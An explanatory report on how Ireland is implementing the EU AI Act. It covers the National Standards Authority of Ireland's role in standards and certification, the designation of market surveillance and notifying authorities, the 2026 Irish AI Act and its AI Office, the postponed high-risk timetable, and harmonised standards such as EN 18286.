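# The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) and Ireland's implementation of the EU AI Act

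## What the AI Act asks of Ireland, and what NSAI does

The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), the country's national standards body, publishes Irish Standards, certifies products and management systems, and runs the State's legal measurement service. Ireland designated other public bodies, not NSAI, to supervise compliance with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Two parts of the system may still depend on NSAI. Companies will look to technical standards for a recognised way to meet the law, and Irish experts help write those standards through NSAI. Some products containing AI also need a check by an outside certifier before they go on sale, and NSAI has said it wants to do such checks. Its chief executive, Geraldine Larkin, wrote in the foreword to NSAI's *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023) that preparations to seek the necessary designation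 were beginning.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in Ireland directly, without an Irish law to repeat its rules, but Ireland has to supply the means of enforcement. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, explains that the duties of companies that make or use AI systems were already part of Irish law, and that the bill added the authorities, the procedure for fines and the criminal penalties.

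Every member state must name at least one notifying authority, which supervises certifiers, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market. Both are "competent authorities" under the Act. Ireland designated its authorities four days before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Many other countries were slower to complete the arrangements. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act had eight entries for 27 member states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

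### Two routes to high risk

These bodies will mostly deal with high-risk AI systems, which must meet strict requirements, including on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product (Annex I of the Act) or because of what people use it for (Annex III).

Annex I lists EU product safety laws. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* sets two conditions, and both must hold. The AI system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment under that law. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product or system meets the legal requirements, and it is "third-party" when someone other than the manufacturer takes part.

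In a lift, software that recognises a person in the doorway and keeps the doors open is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The term does not cover software that only predicts where passengers will be waiting, in order to shorten queues. Amendments of July 2026 made this explicit by excluding systems used only for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, efficiency or quality control. However, if a failure of the queueing software could endanger passengers, it is a safety component, whatever its maker intended it for.

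The AI Act applies differently to products under the two sections of Annex I. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, and for these products the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and the sector's own rules are to set the requirements for AI. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write matching requirements for AI into the machinery law, so the maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot will deal mainly with that law.

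Annex III lists uses of AI rather than products. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical employment use.

A system in one of these areas can escape the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then fit one of four descriptions:

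- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The company decides whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasoning, register the system and show the reasoning to the authorities on request. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling includes automatically evaluating people's personal data to predict their performance at work, so most software for ranking applicants would presumably not qualify.

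### From standard to market surveillance

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For instance, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act gives no figure or test method. Technical standards are meant to fill this gap. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, and JTC 21, a joint committee of two of them, CEN and CENELEC, drafts it. If the Commission then cites the text in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. Shortly before the Act entered into force, NSAI (2024) pointed out that harmonised standards can also start from international ones, provided these fit the aims of the legislation.

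The next step falls to the provider, the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider applies the standard, keeps the technical documentation, runs a quality management system and sees to the conformity assessment. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that meets the requirements another way has to justify its own methods without the presumption of conformity.

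Whether a notified body checks an AI system before sale depends on how the system came to be classed as high-risk. A notified body is an independent organisation officially designated to carry out these checks. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prescribes internal control, meaning that the provider assesses its own system. Software that ranks job applicants can therefore reach employers without a notified body having checked it.

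Biometrics is the exception. A summary in the European Commission's *Article 43* explains that a provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission itself can adopt). Otherwise, it needs a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

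For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. This often involves a notified body, but some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the manufacturer keeps this option for a product containing high-risk AI only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements.

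Standards can partly substitute for certification, since more manufacturers would need a notified body if standards were late or incomplete. Demand for AI certification is therefore also narrower than NSAI expected in 2023, before the Act was final. Larkin's foreword said high-risk systems in general would demonstrate conformity through notified bodies, but under the current law that is true only of some products and some biometric systems.

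The notifying authority makes sure that certifiers are competent. Under Article 28 of the AI Act, it assesses, designates and monitors them. Once it is satisfied with an applicant, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified body".

Accreditation is formal confirmation that a certifier is competent, and in Ireland the Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB) grants it. Under Article 28(2) of the AI Act, a member state may have its national accreditation body assess and monitor certifiers, but the notifying authority keeps the power to designate them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 28 AI Act Notifying authorities*).

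The same article requires notifying authorities to have no conflict of interest with the bodies they supervise. Whatever the government's own reasons were, NSAI's plan to earn fees as a notified body certifying AI products would have been hard to reconcile with supervising such bodies as the notifying authority.

The last link is the market surveillance authority, which deals with systems already on sale or in use. It can investigate, demand corrections and, if necessary, have a system taken off the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops further supply, from a recall, which also applies to systems that customers already have. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, the Commission's AI Office in Brussels is usually in charge rather than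 a national authority. AI in Annex I products is an exception and generally remains with the national authorities.

### NSAI, the Department and INAB

NSAI began as a committee of Forfás, then the State's industrial policy agency. Parliament made it a separate body through a law of July 1996, and the new body was established on 14 April 1997. The Law Reform Commission's *National Standards Authority of Ireland Act 1996* (1996), a consolidated text with amendments up to July 2026, describes it as "an independent statutory body".

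NSAI's independence has limits. The enterprise minister appoints the board of up to 13 members, names its chairperson and can remove any member. The board chooses the chief executive, but needs the minister's approval. The minister also provides NSAI's annual grant and must consent before NSAI can declare an Irish Standard. But the minister must draw the board from the various interests involved in standards and certification, and no single interest may predominate. NSAI is a State agency under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (Enterprise, Trade and Employment until 2025), which was also responsible for the Irish AI bill.

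The 1996 Act gives NSAI thirteen functions, which fall roughly into three kinds of work:

- **Standards.** NSAI formulates and publishes Irish Standards and represents Ireland in European and international standards bodies. Many Irish Standards are European or international texts that it has adopted.
- **Certification.** It certifies that a product, process or practice conforms to an Irish Standard, to the standard of another EU country or to some other recognised specification.
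- **Measurement.** It promotes metrology, the science of measurement, and, as the German portal Kooperation international notes, operates the Legal Metrology service on the minister's behalf. This service deals with measuring instruments used in trade, such as shop scales and fuel pumps.

NSAI has experience of notified body work, a form of certification with legal force. On an undated page of its website, it lists the EU laws under which it is the appointed notified body, including those on medical devices, construction products and weighing machines. NSAI loosely describes this role as overseeing the implementation of the laws. A notified body examines the products of manufacturers that apply to it, and the authorities enforce the laws.

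One of NSAI's thirteen functions under the 1996 Act covers any task arising from EU membership that relates to standardisation, certification or inspection, so long as NSAI does not interfere with the work of other State bodies. The Act does not mention AI, but this wording looks broad enough for NSAI to become a notified body for AI without a change to its own statute. NSAI could also charge for the service, because since September 2023 it has been able to levy fees for any of its functions with the minister's consent. The original Act mentioned fees only for research, tests, investigations and analyses.

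Accreditation is INAB's role and is not among NSAI's thirteen functions. The two are easy to confuse because both are national bodies that vouch for the quality of other people's work. A manufacturer that wants a certificate for its quality management system can apply to NSAI or a competing certifier, but not to INAB, which assesses the certifiers themselves, including NSAI and its competitors. Accreditation by INAB does not make a certifier a notified body, because that requires designation by the notifying authority.

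### The amended timetable

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In the original Act they were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that brought in the 2026 amendments, postponed both dates. The European Parliament and the EU's ministers adopted it in June 2026, as the trade association Leaseurope reported, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. It confirms the new dates:

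| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III would have begun to apply. According to its preamble, the rules were postponed because of delays in preparing the standards and member states' slow progress in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Two of these three causes fall within NSAI's areas of work, although NSAI is one of many participants in the European work on the standards. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are delayed further. The postponement did not change the August 2025 deadline for member states to appoint authorities.

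Product makers are likely to have a busy final year. The Commission's guidelines on fitting AI requirements into a company's existing risk and quality management are due by 1 August 2027. By 2 August, the Commission must specify where an existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply as well. Certifiers that already work under the Section A product laws and want to assess AI must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

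Systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without new certification until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers with nearly finished products a reason to launch before August 2028, so some demand for AI certification may come later than one would expect from the timetable. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

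## How Ireland chose its AI authorities and created an AI Office

The AI Act lets each government decide how many authorities to have and whether to use existing ones or create new ones. Spain created a single agency for AI in 2023. Ireland divided enforcement among existing regulators and set up a new office to coordinate them. It made these decisions in stages between May 2024 and July 2026.

### The 2024 consultation

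The Department opened a public consultation on 21 May 2024, the same day that the EU formally adopted the Act. In the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), officials asked four questions:

- What should the Department consider in deciding on the configuration of the competent authorities?
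- Could the work be combined with the enforcement of other EU laws on digital markets, services and infrastructure?
- How could Ireland's way of implementing the Act strengthen its digital economy, and what would excellent AI regulation look like?
- How could it advance the aims of the national AI strategy, such as public trust?

Only the first question dealt directly with who should enforce the Act. Officials said a distributed model, with several sector regulators, might give better access to expertise but make coordination harder.

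The consultation closed on 16 July 2024 and drew 62 submissions. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation* reports no clear consensus on the structure, but many respondents favoured a hybrid in which a central coordinating body would work with sector authorities.

Most respondents were companies, business groups and professional firms, but trade unions, private individuals, a political party and several public bodies also took part. Four of the public bodies later became AI authorities: the Central Bank, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the telecoms regulator ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority. The list of respondents includes INAB, the accreditation board, but not NSAI.

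In its submission to the consultation, Ibec, Ireland's largest business group, recommended using NSAI's AI roadmap at home and abroad. Ibec also asked the government to let existing certifiers check AI without a burdensome new designation process. This would have suited NSAI, which is already a notified body, but such certifiers still have to apply. The submissions are available in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection with the same title as the consultation paper.

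### One regulator or many

The main argument for sector regulators is that they already know their industries, even if they have to learn about AI. A new AI regulator would have to learn about banks, hospitals and lifts. The Law Society of Ireland, the solicitors' professional body, warned that a central authority might lack ready expertise in finance, law and healthcare and would need extensive help from institutions in those fields. KPMG Law thought a single authority might also be slower to adapt as the technology changed.

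The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, which represents US companies in the country, said in a July 2024 submission that a centralised system could take considerable time and resources to set up. Ireland then had about a year left to name its authorities.

Supporters of a central regulator were more worried about inconsistency. Brightbeam, an Irish AI consultancy, wanted one authority to lead supervision and enforcement so that every sector would follow the Act in the same way. The authority would consult industry groups where it lacked expertise. Brightbeam also wanted small companies and start-ups to have a clear, direct way to get help with the rules. These companies would probably gain the most from having a single regulator to contact, since a multinational can pay lawyers to work out which one to approach.

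The shortage of specialists may be a stronger reason to centralise. The Law Society observed that technical skills are concentrated in a few private companies, which pay far more than regulators do. If every sector regulator needs its own AI experts, the regulators will compete for them with one another as well as with those companies, whereas a central team could serve all the regulators.

Insight, a data research centre run by several Irish universities, advised against giving the Data Protection Commission sole responsibility for regulating AI, though this would have avoided the need for a new body. The Commission was already busy enforcing privacy law, and the researchers expected AI to become its secondary concern. They preferred a new agency, partly because so many large AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

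Supporters of a hybrid model agreed on combining a central body with sector bodies, but disagreed about which should have the power to investigate companies. The American Chamber proposed a single market surveillance authority that would consult the sector bodies. IBM also wanted a central authority to handle oversight and enforcement. KPMG Law would have left sector regulators in charge, with written agreements between them and a national AI office acting partly as a point of liaison. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, divided the work by type of system. Existing product regulators would supervise AI in products, while a central authority such as the Data Protection Commission would deal with banned practices and most of the uses in Annex III.

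Under EU law, the authority that supervises a financial institution must by default also supervise the high-risk AI that the institution uses in its financial services. The Law Society noted that a member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. In Ireland, the Central Bank was the obvious candidate.

### From eight authorities to fifteen

The government chose the distributed model on 4 March 2025. According to Lynch and Davis, it named eight public bodies as future competent authorities and said it would later choose others and a lead regulator to coordinate enforcement.

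The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, signed the first legal designations on 25 July. They are in Statutory Instrument (S.I.) 366 of 2025, published as the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025). A statutory instrument is secondary legislation, which a minister can make without a new Act of parliament. This one divided responsibility for AI in Section A products among regulators by type of product. It made the Central Bank responsible for AI in financial services, and the Data Protection Commission responsible for the most sensitive public uses, such as policing and border control. The minister became the single point of contact, which deals with the public, the European Commission and other member states on the Act. The instrument also designated four notifying authorities to supervise certifiers.

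The table shows the main fields. For products, it follows the existing division of responsibilities, which Ibec had set out in its submission.

| Authority | Field |
|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | Financial services |
| Data Protection Commission | Law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices, including laboratory tests |
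| Health and Safety Authority | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys |
| Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) | Radio equipment |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableways |

These designations left gaps, and S.I. 366 did not assign a market surveillance authority to recruitment software, for example. Burke confirmed a longer list of fifteen authorities in a September press release from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025). The list included the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes, Coimisiún na Meán, the Health Service Executive and the National Transport Authority. The Department's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (S.I. 405 of 2026) then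 designated further market surveillance authorities. These probably included at least some of the bodies on the September list that had no field under S.I. 366.

The government had separately named nine bodies to protect fundamental rights, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Ombudsman for Children. They can demand documentation for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III and ask a market surveillance authority to organise tests if the documentation is not enough. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission are on both lists.

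In September 2025 the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment defended the distributed model as coherent and efficient, arguing that any new task should go to the body already responsible for the area. To a company, though, the result can look less coherent. A bank that uses AI both to assess borrowers and to rank job applicants would answer to the Central Bank for the first system. The second has no direct connection with financial services, so another authority, presumably the Workplace Relations Commission, would supervise it. If the bank bought both systems from the same supplier and both had the same fault, the two regulators could reach different conclusions about it.

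The Department accepted that the model needed central governance. It set up a committee of the authorities and promised a National AI Office by 2 August 2026.

### How the law on the AI Office took shape

The government published an outline of the necessary law, known as a general scheme, on 4 February 2026. A parliamentary committee held hearings on it with selected stakeholders on four days between February and May and ran its own consultation. The bill appeared on 19 June, and parliament scheduled the first main debate for 24 June. Lynch and Davis recorded that, as of 23 June, the committee had still not published its report or the outcome of its consultation.

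President Catherine Connolly signed the bill on 21 July. Parliament had made no amendments, which the law firm Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026) called somewhat unusual. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought nearly all of the Act into operation on 31 July. The Office comes into being on an "establishment day", which the minister sets in a separate order.

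The most important change, made between the February outline and the published bill, was to the Office's role. The outline would have made the Office both the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority, according to *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* by the law firm RPC. The Irish parliament's (Oireachtas) final law, the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, makes the Office the single point of contact in place of the minister but does not itself make it a market surveillance authority. The Act relies on the designation regulations for its list of those authorities.

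The market surveillance authorities hold the powers of investigation. Their officers can enter business premises, inspect records and buy AI products under a cover identity to test them. The authorities can demand a provider's training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. They also decide whether a company may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it. Unless regulations designate the Office as a market surveillance authority, it can do none of this itself. There is also a legal reason to designate it, because the EU Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority.

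### What the AI Office does

The AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann, is responsible for coordinating the competent authorities and is to "encourage" them to apply the AI Act consistently. It helps them share information, supports joint investigations, and must set up a forum where they can cooperate. Its list of functions includes no express power to overrule a regulator or settle a dispute between two of them. In the example of the bank, it could bring the two regulators together, but they would have to reach an agreement themselves.

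The Act allows, but does not require, two market surveillance authorities to sign a cooperation agreement. The agreement lets them exchange information and lets one leave a case to the other. They must publish these agreements, so a company can see in advance how its regulators intend to divide the work.

For the public, the Office comes closer to the single entry point that Brightbeam wanted. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the Office without knowing which regulator is responsible. The Office makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint to the right authority, in which case it must tell the person who complained. People can also complain directly to a market surveillance authority.

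The Office must keep a register of banned AI practices, serious incidents involving high-risk systems and other reported incidents in Ireland. Because the reports come from many regulators, the register could reveal patterns that no single regulator would notice, such as similar failures of the same software in a hospital and a factory.

The Office is also responsible for giving the authorities access to technical, legal and regulatory expertise. This addresses the shortage of specialists and resembles a proposal by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties for a central hub of experts. The Office can hire staff, engage consultants and borrow employees from other public bodies. The amount of help the authorities get will depend on its budget, which the minister sets each year with the consent of the minister for public expenditure. Both ministers must also agree to the number of staff.

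The Office also promotes innovation in AI and public understanding of it. It may run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market. EU law requires each member state to have at least one sandbox. If a sandbox involves personal data, the Office must bring in the Data Protection Commission to supervise that part.

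### How independent the Office is

When the government approved the bill, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) described the Office as "an independent statutory body". The Act makes the Office independent in performing its functions, with exceptions. The minister can direct it in writing to comply with government policies on AI, and it must do so. The minister must lay a copy of each direction before parliament, which makes the direction public.

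The Oireachtas exempted some of the Office's work from these directions. The minister cannot use them to control how the Office coordinates the regulators, supports their joint investigations or gives them access to expertise, and cannot give directions on the part of the Act on fines. Directions can cover promoting innovation and running sandboxes. The government could, for instance, direct the Office to follow a policy of giving priority to Irish start-ups in a sandbox, as long as this was compatible with EU law.

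This division seems reasonable, because promoting an industry is ordinary government policy, while political interference in an investigation would undermine the regulators. However, the protection is incomplete, because the Office must "have regard to" relevant government policies in all of its work, including coordination. This is weaker than a duty to obey, but it applies even where the minister cannot give directions.

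The minister also has influence through appointments. The minister appoints all seven members of the Office's board, including the chairperson. Normally the minister must choose from candidates recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the State's independent recruitment body, but this rule does not apply to the first board. The minister can also designate the first chief executive directly, while the board will choose later ones with the minister's consent. The minister could therefore choose the Office's early leadership alone.

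Members of the Office's board, unlike those of NSAI's, do not have to come from particular interest groups. In 2024 the Irish Congress of Trade Unions asked for one member with knowledge of employees' interests, but the Act does not reserve a seat for such a person. The selection criteria refer only to experience relevant to the Office's functions.

### Where this leaves NSAI

The 2026 Act amended four other laws, including those governing the Central Bank and the consumer protection authority. It did not amend NSAI's statute, so NSAI's functions are unchanged. Because NSAI is not a competent authority, it has no right to a place in the cooperation forum or to the expertise that the Office arranges for the regulators.

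Unlike NSAI, INAB is on the list of bodies with which a market surveillance authority can sign a cooperation agreement, alongside the police, the tax authority and others. Such an agreement could let a regulator that doubts a certifier's work obtain information from INAB about that certifier's competence. The minister can add bodies to the list by regulation, but must consider whether their work relates to matters such as product safety and is necessary for effective supervision of the AI Act. NSAI could make a good case on product safety. Necessity would be harder to show, because regulators don't need an agreement with NSAI to buy and read the standards it publishes.

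NSAI could also contribute less formally if the AI Office asks. Under the Act, the Office's board can appoint outsiders to its committees, and the Office can take public employees on secondment if they and the minister agree. An NSAI specialist could, for example, explain to the regulators what a new AI standard requires and which questions it leaves open.

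## NSAI's AI roadmap and the European standards

In July 2023, two years before Ireland designated its authorities under the AI Act, NSAI published its AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap. The roadmap lists ten actions to prepare the country for the Act, which was still a draft at the time. "Assurance" covers certification and other ways of showing that an AI system meets the rules.

### The 2023 roadmap

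The work began in 2020, when the Department asked NSAI to lead a "Top Team" of experts on AI standards. A year later, the national AI strategy called for a roadmap from the group. NSAI staff wrote it, drawing on the experts' discussions.

NSAI named 53 participants, of whom 23 came from companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Huawei and several Irish start-ups. About 20 came from universities and research centres. Most of the rest worked for public bodies, including the medicines and consumer protection regulators that became AI authorities in 2025. NSAI said civil society also took part, but the list includes no trade union, consumer association or human rights group.

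The most practical promise for companies was a guide showing which standards help with which parts of the Act. NSAI aimed to publish it in early 2024 if the main harmonised standards were ready by then. The first of those standards appeared only in July 2026, so NSAI could not have completed the guide on time.

NSAI also promised an awareness campaign and carried out at least part of it. In November 2023, NSAI, Danish Standards and the European standards bodies organised a webinar on the coming law. The speakers included SoapBox Labs, a small Irish company that had been on the Top Team. In July 2024, NSAI published a short notice for businesses on the Act and its standards.

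NSAI proposed measuring the campaign's success partly by the share of high-risk systems in the EU register that an Irish notified body had assessed. Under the final Act, this share would be a poor measure of awareness, because most uses in Annex III do not require assessment by a notified body.

Besides seeking designation as a notified body, NSAI planned to have a national certification scheme in place before the Act applied. It could not have obtained the designation before July 2025, when Ireland named the authorities that grant it. The roadmap also called for Ireland to appoint regulators early, and Ireland appointed them just before the EU deadline.

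Several actions concerned skills and participation. NSAI wanted more small companies, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public on its AI committee. It promised to explore with the Department whether to pay travel costs for independent experts and civil society representatives, and to encourage researchers to include standards work in their funding proposals.

Some of the roadmap's assumptions about the Act proved wrong. NSAI's timetable had the rules starting in 2025, and NSAI expected a single national supervisory authority, which would produce a tool to determine whether a system is high-risk. Ireland instead divided supervision among many regulators, so no body automatically inherited the job of producing the tool. The AI Office would be a natural candidate.

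### How Ireland takes part

NSAI is the Irish member of CEN and CENELEC, which run JTC 21. It has had a national committee on AI since 2018. This is called a mirror committee because it follows the work of JTC 21 and of SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

Irish experts can join the working groups that draft the standards. Each finished draft goes to the national standards bodies for an "enquiry", in which they vote and send comments. The Irish committee forms a position on the draft, and NSAI votes accordingly. JTC 21 then deals with the comments, and a second, formal vote normally follows. CEN and CENELEC standards apply in identical form in 34 countries, so Ireland cannot rewrite a text once the others have approved it.

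An Irish company that wants to influence a standard can ask to join the committee or comment on a draft through NSAI's website. Commenting takes much less time and probably suits most small firms better.

In 2023 Ireland's most prominent roles were in international standards work. An Irish expert led SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, for which NSAI provided the secretariat, and a member of the Irish committee edited ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. NSAI said its experts were active in JTC 21's working groups but did not mention any comparable role there.

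JTC 21 met in Dublin on 12–14 February 2024. According to NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI*, Microsoft and NSAI jointly hosted over 80 experts at Microsoft's Irish offices. This was the committee's first full meeting since EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI Act, and it coincided with a vote on the text by European Parliament committees. NSAI and ADAPT, an Irish research centre, also held a public discussion at Trinity College's business school. Hosting the meeting made it easier for Irish experts to attend but gave Ireland no additional vote.

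### Articles 40 and 41

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, providers that follow a harmonised standard benefit from a presumption of conformity. A regulator that disputes conformity has to show what is wrong. Authorities can still act against a system that turns out to be dangerous.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a standard published by CEN and CENELEC for citation only after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the Act.

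Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a fallback if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered a text that does not fit the request. It can also do so if the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. In each case, there must be no cited standard for the requirements in question and none expected within a reasonable time.

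Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are less optional, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

### An example: the quality management standard

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for designing and testing the AI, managing data and risks, monitoring the product after sale, reporting serious incidents and deciding who is responsible for what.

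EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft, is the standard for this duty. Its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

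A company in Cork with 30 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants would assess its own system. With only Article 17 to work from, it would have to decide for itself how detailed its test records should be, or when a change to the software needs a new review. EN 18286 gives it a structure for such decisions. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard offers a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17. If a body such as the Workplace Relations Commission later inspected the company, both could use the standard as a common reference.

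It is less clear whether following EN 18286 creates a formal presumption that a company complies with Article 17. In its request for the standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself. On a literal reading, following EN 18286 might only be strong evidence of compliance with Article 17. The distinction may matter little in practice, since the Commission has reviewed and cited the standard for this purpose.

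Compliance with EN 18286 also cannot establish that the software ranks people accurately or fairly, because a company can follow orderly procedures and still make a poor product. Compliance with this standard alone does not let a manufacturer of AI products avoid a notified body, because the standard does not cover all of the AI requirements.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

In 2023 NSAI expected ISO/IEC 42001, then almost finished, to provide the basis for conformity assessment. JTC 21 was considering it for adoption as a European standard. NSAI had good reason to hope for its adoption, because an Irish expert was editing the text and many companies would have preferred a single global standard.

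JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead of using ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set its own objectives and choose suitable controls for its risks. The AI Act is closer to a product safety law. It protects the health, safety and rights of people affected by a particular system, and a provider cannot opt out of duties it considers unsuitable.

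An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under it. The Cork company could still reuse much of the work behind the certificate, such as its staff training and internal audits, but would have to check what else Article 17 requires.

### The standards in late 2026

The Commission's original request of May 2023 covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had cited a standard for only one of them, quality management.

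JTC 21 has published 18 standards and is developing another 35, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The published ones include technical reports, which give no presumption of conformity, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

The drafts that matter most to providers are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, both went out for enquiry in May 2026. The catalogue entry for the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, lists February 2025 as the due date for that stage, so the draft was more than fifteen months late. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

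The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around the start of September 2027, and providers of Annex III systems will have three months to apply it before the rules start in December.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. This makes the enquiry more important for a small country, because it may be the last chance to vote on a text, and a good Irish comment may arrive too late to change it. A smaller drafting group was also to finish the most delayed texts. The law firm CMS reported that several JTC 21 members had warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

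Delays to the standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Without the postponement, providers would have had to interpret the general requirements themselves, and perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived.

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. This would have protected companies from further delays in the standards, but slow committee work could have delayed the law. The final text sets fixed dates, which prevents this but leaves providers with the risk that some standards will still be missing when the rules apply.

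### Who writes the standards

Critics object that companies have too much influence over texts with legal force. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, found that 78 of the 143 members of JTC 21, or 55%, represented companies or consultancies. Almost a quarter of these came from US companies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

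National bodies vote on the finished drafts, so a majority of seats does not prove that companies control the result. But those who write a draft decide what the others react to. Large companies can pay employees to attend meetings for years, which few charities or start-ups can afford. NSAI recognised part of this problem when it proposed helping with travel costs.

The second part of the objection concerns fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how to measure whether recruitment software rejects more women than men, but how large a difference is acceptable, and what could justify it, are questions of law and politics. This objection is weaker against EN 18286, which is mostly about procedures, than against the unfinished standards on risk and data, where a committee may have to decide which risks are acceptable or what data is adequate.

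Secrecy makes the influence hard to judge. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU institutions, that the public could not see the experts' affiliations or the minutes of meetings. The complaint relied partly on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Irish case concerned defective stone in a building.

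The standards bodies reply that their process is open. Any national member can take part in an enquiry, and JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness. Its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help all interested groups contribute. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

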